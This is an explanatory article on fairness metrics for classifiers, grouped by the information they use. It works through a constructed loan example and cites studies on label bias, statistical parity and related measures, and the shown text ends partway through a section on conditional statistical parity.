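# Fairness metrics for classifiers, grouped by the information they use

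## What information can a fairness metric use?

A fairness metric is a number, or sometimes a pass-or-fail condition, that describes how a decision procedure treats people who differ in a characteristic such as sex or race. Most fairness metrics apply to classifiers, which are computer programs that sort cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, courts use them to estimate whether the police will re-arrest a defendant before trial, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease. Concern about fairness predates these programs. Psychometricians were studying the fairness of educational tests in the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018).

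Researchers have proposed more than a hundred fairness metrics, and the same classifier can be fair by some and unfair by others, partly because the metrics use different information. Some require only the decisions and each loan applicant's sex. Others also require information about who later repaid, how similar two applicants are, or which of an applicant's circumstances cause others.

### The vocabulary of a loan decision

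Suppose a bank trains a classifier on its records of past borrowers to predict who will repay a loan. Each record contains a *label* (Y), the outcome recorded for that person, such as "repaid the loan". A label can be wrong, as can happen in pretrial risk assessment, where the label is usually re-arrest. Mitchell and colleagues observe that if the police are more likely to re-arrest members of one group after a crime, that group will look more criminal in the data, whatever the true rates of offending.

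The record also contains the *protected attribute* (G), the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, and the *features* (X), everything else the classifier receives about a person. In credit, employment and housing, discrimination law specifies the protected characteristics. An analyst needs G to compare groups, whether or not the classifier takes it as an input.

The classifier uses its inputs to compute a *score* (S), an estimate of the probability that the label is positive. The bank converts the score into a yes-or-no *decision* (D), usually by approving everyone who scores above a *threshold* and refusing the rest. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) gives the example of Alice, a married woman of 22 who applies for a twelve-month loan of 1,567 Deutschmarks to buy a television. She is a skilled employee with four years in her job. A classifier estimates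 an 88 percent probability that her credit is good, so the decision is "good", which matches her label in the dataset.

When a bank raises its threshold, some decisions change but none of the scores do. The bank refuses more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid. Consumer credit scores work the same way, on a scale from 300 to 850. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives 620 as a common cutoff for prime-rate loans in the United States.

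A *positive* label or decision is one coded as 1, whether or not the outcome is good. In lending, the positive label is repayment and the positive decision is approval; in pretrial assessment, the positive label is re-arrest and the positive decision is detention. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose label is positive. Notation varies between papers; Hardt and colleagues, for instance, write A for the protected attribute and R for the score.

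### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and the bank approves 60 people, of whom 48 repay. In group B, 40 applicants would repay, and the bank approves 50 people, of whom 32 repay. The base rates are therefore 60 percent and 40 percent. The remaining counts follow by subtraction. For example, 48 of the 60 people in group A who would repay got a loan, so 12 did not.

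| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 12 | 18 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negative) | 28 | 42 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts people by decision and label. Its four cells are called true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. "Positive" or "negative" refers to the decision, and "true" or "false" refers to whether the label matches it. Many metrics use rates calculated from this table. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a positive label who receive a positive decision, and the *false positive rate* is the share of people with a negative label who receive a positive decision.

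A real bank could not fill in the two rows for refused applicants, because it can observe repayment only among the people it lent to. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem under the name *selective labels*. Analysts of real loan data must either study only past borrowers or assume something about the people the bank refused. In the constructed example, those two rows contain assumed outcomes.

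The eight counts do not show what scores the applicants received, whether the bank applied one threshold or two, what it knew about their incomes, or why fewer people in group B would repay.

### Five kinds of information, six groups of metrics

Sorting fairness metrics by the information they use comes from Verma and Rubin. They reviewed six years of publications from the major machine learning and fairness conferences and journals, followed up the references, and kept the 20 most prominent definitions. Two use only the predicted outcome (the decision), seven use the predicted and actual outcomes, four use the predicted probability and the actual outcome, three use the similarity of individuals, and four use causal reasoning. Verma and Rubin mainly wanted to explain the definitions, and they applied most of them to a single classifier for German credit data to show why it passed some and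 failed others.

*Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) adopts the five categories unchanged. It also notes that metrics in the first three use no personal characteristic except the protected attribute, whereas those in the last two use more information. Similarity metrics also use the other features, and causal metrics add a graph of how the features influence one another and the outcome.

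*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added a sixth category, for metrics on dataset labels. The paper is a survey of 341 publications on methods for making classifiers less biased. The category is there because some of those methods alter the training data before anyone trains a classifier on it, and researchers who work on them want to measure the dataset itself, when there are labels but no decisions or scores.

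Besides the protected attribute, an analyst may have five inputs: labels, decisions, scores, a *similarity measure* (a rule for how alike two people are for the purpose of the decision) and a *causal graph* (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects). These five inputs give six groups of metrics because decisions can be used in two ways. An analyst can compare decisions across groups of people directly, or can first check them against the labels.

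| Group of metrics | Inputs | Example metric |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the dataset | Y, G | Mean difference: the gap between two groups' base rates |
| Decisions alone | D, G | Statistical parity: equal rates of positive decisions across groups |
| Decisions with labels | D, Y, G | Equalized odds: equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups |
| Scores with labels | S, Y, G | Calibration within groups: in every group, a share s of the people scored s have a positive label |
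| Similarity | D or S, X, G, a similarity measure | Swap test: changing only a person's protected attribute leaves the decision the same |
| Causal model | D or S, X, G, a causal graph | Counterfactual fairness: a person's prediction would be the same had their protected attribute been different, with everything it causes changed accordingly |

The rows are not watertight, and some metrics fit two of them.

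### How much use each group gets

The 324 publications with experiments in Hort and colleagues' survey used 109 different metrics in total. The largest category is decisions with labels, with 31 metrics, followed by causal reasoning with 27 and decisions alone with 22. The other three categories contain 13 or fewer each.

Those figures are counts of the metrics researchers have invented, and the pattern of use is quite different. Statistical parity difference appears in 136 papers and equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, in 91. Disparate impact and the closely related p-rule, which compare rates of positive decisions as a ratio, appear in 60, and equalized odds in 51. The six most used metrics all use decisions, with or without labels. The causal category is large mainly because researchers keep proposing new metrics for it. Only four papers adopted counterfactual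 fairness, the best known of them. The swap test (which Hort and colleagues, like Verma and Rubin, call "causal discrimination") appears in seven papers and mean difference in six. The average paper used two metrics, and 45 percent used only one.

These counts come from one survey, which covers methods for tabular data and last searched databases in July 2022. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) gives a later count from software engineering, based on 95 studies and a search updated in September 2025. Average odds difference, which averages the group gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, appeared in 26 studies. Statistical parity appeared in 25, equal opportunity in 24, disparate impact in 13 and counterfactual fairness in 2. Metrics built on decisions are clearly the most common in both collections. Statistical parity's share is about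 26 percent here and 42 percent in the earlier survey, but the two collections differ too much for this to show a trend.

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 metrics in 42 articles. Of these, 48 require outcome labels, with 22 applied to probabilities and 26 to decisions. Clinicians often receive a risk estimate instead of a yes or no, which may explain why probabilities matter more in medicine than in other fields. Only two of the 63 metrics compare individuals. The review excluded causal metrics that require counterfactual predictions, so its count doesn't show how rare those are.

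*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) includes a category for individual and counterfactual metrics, but none of the 35 studies it reviews used one. Sixteen of the studies compared some form of accuracy across groups, and eight compared calibration. Although the review was published in 2026, it covers literature only up to November 2022, so its count is only a few months more recent than the one by Hort and colleagues.

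### Identical inputs, identical values

If two situations have the same values for all of a metric's inputs, the metric cannot distinguish them, however much they differ in other ways. This limits what each group of metrics can distinguish, and the limit can be identified before anyone collects data.

Suppose the bank in the constructed example had chosen its 50 borrowers from group B by lottery, while still assessing group A with care. It would still have approved 60 people from group A and 50 from group B, so every metric that uses only decisions and group membership would keep its value. Metrics that also use labels can change, because a lottery would on average pick 20 of the 40 people in group B who would repay, while the bank in the example picked 32. A paper that reports a single metric, as nearly half of those in the Hort survey did, gives no information about such differences if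 they depend on data the metric doesn't use.

A metric can have the same value in two situations even when its inputs differ, because most metrics discard some of the information in their inputs. For example, an analyst who compares only true positive rates uses the labels but learns nothing about how the bank treats people who would default.

Hardt and colleagues call a metric *oblivious* if it uses only labels, decisions or scores, and the protected attribute. Outsiders can often use only oblivious metrics, because companies keep the formula behind a score and its training data private. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases that have very different explanations but match on every oblivious input, so no oblivious metric can distinguish them. One can think of the two cases as a profiling lender and a wealth lender.

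Both cases have two groups of equal size. Group g and label y are each coded as +1 or −1. The score can be any number, and a higher score means repayment is more likely.

For the profiling lender, a person in group g has label y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2gy)), which gives base rates of about 88 and 12 percent in the two groups. The lender has a feature, such as financial activity, that is related to the group only through the label. Its value is y plus normal noise with variance 1. The most accurate score adds the person's group to this feature, so S = g + y + noise. Two people with the same financial activity therefore get different scores if they belong to different groups.

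The wealth lender has one feature, wealth, and uses it directly as the score. Repayment depends only on wealth. A person with wealth s has label y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2ys)). The distribution of wealth differs between the two groups. In group g, it is a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, one centred on g + 1 with weight 1/(1 + e^(−2g)) and the other centred on g − 1 with weight 1/(1 + e^(2g)).

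These weights are the probabilities of the labels +1 and −1 for the profiling lender, so within each group the two lenders' scores have the same distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y given score s and group g for the profiling lender is 1/(1 + e^(−2ys)), because the terms in g cancel. This is also the wealth lender's formula. The joint distribution of label, group and score is therefore the same for both lenders, so any oblivious metric must class both scores as fair or both as unfair.

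Access to the features does not by itself solve this problem. Hardt and colleagues show that one dataset of group, financial activity and wealth, where wealth is the sum of the other two, can fit either account. To tell the lenders apart, an analyst has to interpret the features or assume what causes what.

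## What do the labels in a dataset show before a classifier is trained?

A bank can compare the labels of different groups before it trains a classifier. Suppose the 200 people in the constructed example are the training data, with base rates of 60 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B.

### Measuring the gap

Hort and colleagues list three metrics for this comparison: mean difference, slift and elift. Label disparate impact, a ratio of base rates, is also common. In the formulas below, p(A) and p(B) are the base rates of the two groups, and p is the base rate of the whole dataset.

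| Metric | Formula | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | p(A) − p(B) | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Label disparate impact | p(B) / p(A) | 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67 |
| slift | the smallest ε for which e^(−ε) ≤ p(g) / p(h) ≤ e^ε for every pair of groups g and h | largest ratio 1.5, so ε ≈ 0.41 |
| elift | the smallest ε for which e^(−ε) ≤ p(g) / p ≤ e^ε for every group g | ratios 1.2 and 0.8, so ε ≈ 0.22 |

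The parameter ε (epsilon) is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the most extreme ratio, and it is zero when all base rates are equal. For slift, ε is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. For elift, ε is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, because 0.8 is further from 1 than 1.2 is on a logarithmic scale.

The names are short for "selection lift" and "extended lift", and they are older than these formulas. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) defines both as ratios of the rates at which people are denied a benefit such as credit. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues rewrote them with positive labels and ε in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019), building on differential fairness, a metric from *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds and colleagues, 2018).

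Epsilon is useful when there are many groups, such as every combination of sex and race, because one number covers the widest gap among them. A value of ε that holds for all the combinations also holds for sex alone and for race alone. The base rate for women, for example, is a weighted average of the base rates for women of each race, so it lies within their range. The reverse isn't true, because men and women can have equal base rates overall while some combinations differ widely.

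Ratios have the drawback of depending on which label the analyst counts. If 95 percent of one group and 90 percent of another repay, the ratio of repayment rates is only 1.06, but the ratio of default rates is 2. The mean difference is 0.05 in size either way. In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) compared measures on data with known amounts of discrimination. When positive labels were very rare or very common, ratio measures could indicate strong discrimination where there was almost none. Elift was more stable than the other ratios, but Žliobaitė still recommended differences.

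AI Fairness 360 (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), an open-source Python toolkit from IBM, separates *dataset metrics* from *classification metrics*. A dataset metric takes one dataset as input, while a classification metric takes two, one with the true labels and one with the predicted labels. The dataset metrics include the difference and ratio of base rates, as well as *consistency*, which compares each person's label with the labels of people who have similar features. Consistency cannot be computed in the loan example because the eight counts contain no features.

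The toolkit uses the names "statistical parity difference" and "disparate impact" both for metrics computed from labels and for metrics computed from decisions. In the loan example, the statistical parity difference is 0.20 in size for the labels but 0.10 for the decisions, so a reader who sees either name in a paper needs to check whether the researchers used labels or decisions.

### Four explanations for the same labels

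A gap in base rates can arise in several ways. Each of these histories would give the bank exactly the same 200 labels:

- Sixty people in group A and 40 in group B repaid, perhaps because incomes differ.
- Sixty people in each group repaid, but a prejudiced clerk recorded 20 late payers in group B as defaulters and overlooked late payments in group A.
- Sixty people in each group repaid, but the bank used "never missed a payment" as a stand-in for repayment, and 20 of the repayers in group B had irregular wages and sometimes paid late.
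- Group B had 150 borrowers, of whom 90 repaid. The bank kept the files of all 60 defaulters, for its debt collectors, but only 40 of the repayers' files.

Mean difference, label disparate impact, slift and elift use only labels and group membership, so they have the same values in all four cases. But the bank's best response depends on which case it faces. It could correct the clerk's entries, choose another label or recover the missing files, but none of these would help if the difference in repayment were real.

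Statistical corrections for biased labels have to assume one of these explanations. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, model a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal base rates, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. The recorded probability of label y for a person with features x is then proportional to the true probability multiplied by e^(−λc(x, y)), where c expresses the fairness condition and λ is the strength of the bias. An analyst can then undo the bias by weighting some training examples more than others.

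In the loan example, raising group B's repayment rate to 60 percent means counting each repayer in group B 2.25 times as heavily as each defaulter. The 40 repayers then count as 90 out of a weighted total of 150, which is 60 percent. These weights are right if the bank lost repayers' files. If fewer people in group B really repaid, the same weights would train the classifier on repayments that never happened. Jiang and Nachum acknowledge that learning the true labels is difficult without additional assumptions, and the labels can't show whether the assumption of equal base rates is correct.

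*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment that tested whether fairness metrics could distinguish between these explanations after a classifier had been trained. The experiment used 129,993 records of US citizens, each with a score for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. With a cutoff of 0.5 on this score, 54 percent of white people and 12 percent of Black people had a positive label.

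The researchers added two kinds of bias, separately and together. For label bias, they lowered the cutoff to 0.3 for white people and raised it to 0.7 for Black people. For sample bias, they kept 80 percent of white people with high scores, 20 percent of white people with low scores, and every Black person. The sampling alone would raise the positive rate among white people to about 82 percent without changing any label. They then trained a classifier on each version and applied six metrics to its predictions.

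Hinnefeld and colleagues ran these tests twice. In one run, they used only white people's records and assigned race at random, so there was no real difference between the groups. All six metrics correctly showed the least bias in the unaltered data. In the other run, they used the original records and treated the large gap between the groups as real. All six metrics then showed substantial bias even in the unaltered data, and most barely changed when label bias was added. They concluded that none of the six could distinguish bias from a legitimate difference in positive rates.

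### Predicting cost in place of illness

A well-known case of a badly chosen label comes from US health care, where health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's health care costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was.

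Cost is a poor measure of illness when access to care is unequal. White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so they have higher costs, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains. Places in extra-care programmes are limited, so a patient whose predicted cost understates their illness can lose a place to someone healthier.

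Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

This could happen even if the costs were accurate. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) reports that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. An analyst with only costs and race could not have found the bias without a second measure of need. There might not even have been a label gap, because if one group is sicker but less is spent on each illness, the two differences can cancel out. The paper compares three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and reports that a sample of 1,024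 patients, 3 percent of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased one.

### Does a gap in the labels predict a gap in the decisions?

Even when a bank trusts its labels, the classifier it trains on them may have a larger or smaller gap between groups than the labels do. Suppose the bank knew nothing about applicants except their group. The most accurate classifier would approve everyone in group A, because 60 percent of them repay, and refuse everyone in group B, because 60 percent of them default. The gap of 0.20 in the labels would become a gap of 1.00 in the decisions. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly, the gap would stay at 0.20.

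In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) measured how closely the gap between groups' positive rates in the training labels moves with the gap in a classifier's predictions. They calculated each gap as both a difference and a ratio. They tested four types of classifier on five datasets, which gave eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They repeated each case with 50 random splits, for 1,600 evaluations.

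When Shome and colleagues trained classifiers on 60 percent of the available training data, so that the labels varied more between repetitions, the label metrics and prediction metrics were mostly positively correlated. With all the training data, the correlation was much weaker. They suggest that classifiers trained on more data can overcome some of the bias in it. A simpler possible explanation is that large training sets overlap so much that the label metric hardly changes between repetitions, which leaves little variation to correlate with the prediction metric. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Varying the number of features also produced little correlation, as expected, because removing a feature can change the predictions but not the labels.

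Researchers can get a wider range of dataset bias by creating it deliberately. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) did this with AffectNet, a collection of face photographs labelled with emotions. They made 66 training sets with varying gender or race bias, repeated the process three times, and trained a standard image classifier on each set, which gave 198 dataset-classifier pairs.

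Some of the training sets had *stereotypical bias*, meaning the mix of groups differed between emotions, for example with too many women among the happy faces. The researchers measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 when group and label are unrelated and 1 when they are as strongly associated as possible. In the loan example, it equals the mean difference, 0.20, because the groups are the same size and half of all labels are positive. Other training sets had *representational bias*, meaning one group was over- or under-represented across all emotions.

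Cramér's V had a rank correlation above 0.53 with each of seven metrics of classifier bias, and of 0.70 with a multiclass version of statistical parity. Across all the experiments, measures of representational bias had correlations below 0.15 in absolute value. In the experiments that varied only representation, however, the correlation with one classifier metric, based on differences in true positive rates, reached 0.83. This matters for mean difference, slift and label disparate impact, which don't depend on group size. If group B had ten people and four repaid, all three would be unchanged.

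These are correlations between rankings, so they don't show how large a gap to expect in the classifier. Cramér's V was higher when the researchers biased one emotion than when they biased two in opposite directions, but most of the classifier metrics showed more bias in the second case. The race and gender labels were another model's estimates.

A metric computed on the training labels is the same whichever classifier is trained on them, but the classifier also affects bias. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven models for recognising facial expressions. ResNet and XceptionNet, which use an older type of image network, had the lowest overall bias. ViT and CLIP, which use the newer transformer design, had the highest, although they were often at least as accurate.

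Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the decision process. They paired similar people from different groups and used an explanation method to estimate how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction. They called the process fair if the explanations matched across the pairs. By rewarding or penalising such matches during training, they could produce a fair or an unfair process from the same data. The table gives their results for four of the seven datasets, averaged over ten runs.

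| Dataset | Gap in labels | Gap in decisions, ordinary training | Gap in decisions, fair process | Gap in decisions, unfair process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.055 | 0.178 |
| COMPAS (reoffending, by race) | 0.132 | 0.239 | 0.261 | 0.284 |
| LSAT (law school data, by race) | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.004 | 0.255 |
| Synthetic data | 0.295 | 0.336 | 0.222 | 0.342 |

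With ordinary training, the decision gap is close to the label gap for Adult and LSAT, but nearly twice as large for COMPAS. This may be because the COMPAS features predict reoffending poorly (68 percent accuracy), which would make the classifier more like the bank that knows only an applicant's group. Adult and LSAT have almost the same label gap, but with a fair process their decision gaps are very different, and LSAT's nearly disappears.

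Shome and colleagues wrote that a classifier cannot be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased. Wang and colleagues produced counterexamples. They randomly assigned people in six datasets to two groups, so that group and label were unrelated, and then trained classifiers to have an unfair decision process. The gaps in decisions between the groups ranged from 0.206 to 0.466. Ordinary training might well not produce such gaps, because these classifiers were made unfair deliberately. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the decision process matters more than the data therefore depends partly on how strongly they trained for unfairness.

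They also varied the bias in the labels and the bias in the classifier together, using synthetic data and a simple classifier whose preference for one group they set by hand. Across 2,500 combinations, the two biases added up when they favoured the same group and cancelled out when they favoured opposite groups. A classifier trained on heavily biased labels could therefore show almost no gap between the groups in its decisions.

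A label metric is most useful as a warning when the data change and everything else stays the same. Suppose the bank retrains its classifier every month with the same features, method and threshold. If the mean difference jumps from 0.20 to 0.30, the bank has good reason to check its records before training again, and the check takes almost no effort. If the bank instead adds a feature, switches classifier type or moves its threshold, its decisions can change a lot while the label metric stays at 0.20.

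After training, an analyst can measure how far the classifier has departed from its labels. *Fair Enough* (2021), which tests 30 fairness metrics, includes one for this called *bias amplification*, the ε of the decisions minus the ε of the labels. Here ε covers the ratios for both positive and negative outcomes. For the bank, ε is about 0.41 for the labels and 0.22 for the decisions, so bias amplification is about −0.18. The gap narrowed because the bank approved 60 people in group A, where 60 would repay, and 50 in group B, where only 40 would repay.

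## What do decisions alone show?

An analyst can compare the bank's approval rates for two groups without knowing whether anyone repaid. In the constructed example, the bank approves 60 of the 100 applicants from group A and 50 of the 100 from group B.

### Differences and ratios

The three most common metrics of this kind all use two rates, r(A) and r(B), which are the shares of groups A and B that receive a positive decision.

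| Metric | Formula | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | r(A) − r(B) | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Disparate impact ratio | r(B) / r(A) | 0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83 |
| p-rule | the smaller of r(B) / r(A) and r(A) / r(B), as a percentage | the smaller of 0.83 and 1.20, so 83 percent |

Some papers subtract in the other order, which would make the bank's difference −0.10. With more than two groups, analysts usually report the largest difference or the smallest ratio between any two of them, according to *The zoo of Fairness metrics in Machine Learning* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2021).

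The ratio comes from the *four-fifths rule*, a US employment guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The bank's ratio of 0.83 meets this threshold. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) restated the rule as a formal definition for datasets. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) used the more general p-rule, which allows any percentage p in place of 80.

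Unlike the disparate impact ratio, the p-rule has no direction. If the bank had approved 50 people from group A and 60 from group B, the ratio would be 1.20 and the p-rule would still be 83 percent. An analyst who checks only that the ratio is above 0.8 can therefore miss a gap in the other direction. Which direction is adverse depends on what the classifier predicts. If a positive decision means "will default", a ratio above 1 is bad for group B.

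Differences and ratios between approval rates can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a more cautious lender approves 10 percent of group A and 6 percent of group B. The difference is 4 percentage points, and the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.6.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| The cautious lender | 10% | 6% | 0.04 | 0.60 |

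The cautious lender is fairer than the bank by the difference but less fair by the ratio. The usual cutoffs also give conflicting results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applies two research conventions, a difference below 0.1 and a ratio of at least 0.8. The cautious lender meets only the first, and the bank meets only the second, though it narrowly misses the first.

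The difference measures how many people the gap affects, which is 10 in 100 at the bank and 4 in 100 at the cautious lender. The ratio compares one person's chances with another's. At the cautious lender, an applicant from group B is 60 percent as likely to be approved as one from group A. For a scarce benefit, such as a job that goes to 2 percent of applicants, the difference can't be large even if one group gets nothing. But the ratio depends on which decision the analyst counts, as it did for labels. The cautious lender's refusal rates, 90 and 94 percent, have a ratio of 0.96. Publishing both approval rates is safest.

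The rates also show how many people get the benefit at all, which neither summary does. Narla tested a tool that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise their rates. In one test, which compared borrowers by income using loan records from the online lender Lending Club, the ratios for the two classifiers reached 0.973 and 0.992, almost perfect parity. However, the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income quartile. A lender that used these predictions would have achieved parity by refusing about ten times as many people.

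### Measuring without outcomes

A bank can compute all three metrics on the day it makes its decisions, without waiting years to see who repays. It can also include the people it refused, whose repayment it will never observe. In hiring, there may be no trustworthy outcome to wait for. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, point out that a label such as "hired" records a human judgement, which can be biased. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, says that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

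Comparing decisions can also reveal discrimination by a classifier that never receives the protected attribute. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a credit card company that used a tracking network to choose which cards to show visitors to its website. The network sorted people into 66 market segments, using data such as their location, browsing and shopping. Such data can reveal someone's race even if no field records it. If the company showed Black and white visitors the better cards at different rates, a parity metric would detect the difference, however race entered the decision. Under exact parity, the decision someone received gives no information about their group.

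A gap does not show that the classifier used group membership, though. The wealth lender described earlier never considers an applicant's group, but any single threshold on its scores would give the two groups different approval rates.

### Equal rates, badly chosen people

Parity metrics measure how many people in each group receive a positive decision, but not which people do. Dwork and colleagues use three counterexamples to argue that this makes statistical parity an inadequate definition of fairness.

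In the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, an organisation deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. In the constructed example, group B contains 60 people who would default and 40 who would repay. In an extreme case, the bank lends only to the 60 who would default and treats group A as before. It now approves 60 percent of each group, so the difference is 0, the ratio is 1 and the p-rule is 100 percent. Every borrower from group B then defaults, compared with 20 percent of those from group A, and the bank can use this record as a reason to stop lending to group B.

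Choosing carefully in one group and by lottery in the other, as in the earlier example, can have a similar but milder effect. Makhlouf and colleagues call this *masking* when it is done deliberately to hide prejudice. Dwork and colleagues report that something similar apparently happens at firms that are audited on whether they interview enough minority candidates. The firms invite enough minority candidates, but take less care to find the ones most likely to get the job.

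The *reduced utility* example involves no ill will. Suppose the most talented students in one group tend to study engineering and the less talented finance, while in the other group the reverse is true. An employer unaware of this recruits finance graduates from both groups at equal rates. Because it ignores group membership, it gets the strongest candidates from one group and the weakest from the other.

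In *subset targeting*, an advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of two groups, but picks people who are likely to want the product in the first group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the second. Nearly all the customers then come from the first group.

An analyst can detect the first two problems once they have some measure of who was qualified, such as repayment. They can detect subset targeting from decisions alone if they know which subsets to compare.

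### Why a perfect classifier fails

A classifier that makes no mistakes approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, so its approval rates equal the base rates. In the constructed example, its difference and ratio would match those of the labels, 0.20 and 0.67, so it would fail the four-fifths test. The bank in the example makes 50 mistakes in 200 decisions but does better on all three metrics.

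Many researchers see this as a defect. To reach parity, even a bank that could predict repayment perfectly would have to make at least 20 mistakes. For example, it could approve 50 people from each group by refusing 10 people in group A who would repay and accepting 10 in group B who would default. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of predicted illness in men and women when the illness is more common in one sex.

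Parity can also require treating people differently because of their group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues studied decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They defined the benefit of a rule as the violent crime it prevents minus the cost of detention. The rule with the greatest benefit applies one risk threshold to everyone. If detention rates must be equal across races, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each race. A court might detain white defendants with risk scores above 4 but Black defendants only with scores above 6.

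Zafar and colleagues avoided separate thresholds by using the protected attribute only during training, so the finished classifier does not need anyone's group as an input. The p-rule is awkward to train for directly because it changes only when somebody crosses the boundary between approval and refusal. They instead limited the covariance between the protected attribute and people's distance from that boundary. In their experiments, the loss of accuracy was often small.

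The case for statistical parity starts from the fact that labels can be wrong. The prejudiced clerk from the earlier example recorded 20 of group B's 60 repayers as defaulters. A classifier that reproduced the clerk's records exactly would approve 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Its error rate would be zero on any metric that compares decisions with labels, but its statistical parity difference would be 0.20. A classifier can't satisfy statistical parity simply by agreeing with the labels, which is an advantage for someone who distrusts them.

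Castelnovo and colleagues extend the argument to accurate labels. If a biased rating system gives one group lower ratings, members of that group may pay higher interest and default more often as a result. Their repayment records would be correct, but a bank that relied on those records would continue the original unfairness.

Both arguments can be right about different cases. Zafar and colleagues consider parity well suited to training data that record biased past decisions, but potentially misleading when someone can check whether those decisions were correct. An analyst cannot tell from the metric which case applies, because its value is 0.20 in both. Bargh recommends comparing base rates before relying on parity, because parity conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. That is sensible when the labels are accurate, but a biased clerk would distort the base rates too.

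Even when parity is the right target, reaching it does not correct the individual decisions. To approve 60 people from group B, the bank with the prejudiced clerk must add 20 of the 60 people its records list as defaulters. If it picks them at random, it will approve, on average, about seven of the 20 people the clerk wronged.

### Comparing people with the same income

*Conditional statistical parity* requires equal decision rates among people who share certain "legitimate" features. If L stands for those features, the condition is P(D = 1 | G = A, L = l) = P(D = 1 | G = B, L = l) for every value l. If income is one of these features, a bank's overall approval rates can differ between groups because their incomes do. In the pretrial example of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, courts would detain Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. *The Fairness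 Field Guide* (2022) traces the idea to researchers who wanted to separate explainable from illegal discrimination in 2013.

The metric needs more than decisions and group membership, although Verma and Rubin classify it with statistical parity because it uses no labels. The table below divides the bank's applicants by income, with one possible breakdown for group B and two for group A. All three are consistent with the overall approval rates of 50 and 60 percent.

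| Approved | Group B | Group A, first version | Group A, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 20 of 25 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Lower income | 30 of 75 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

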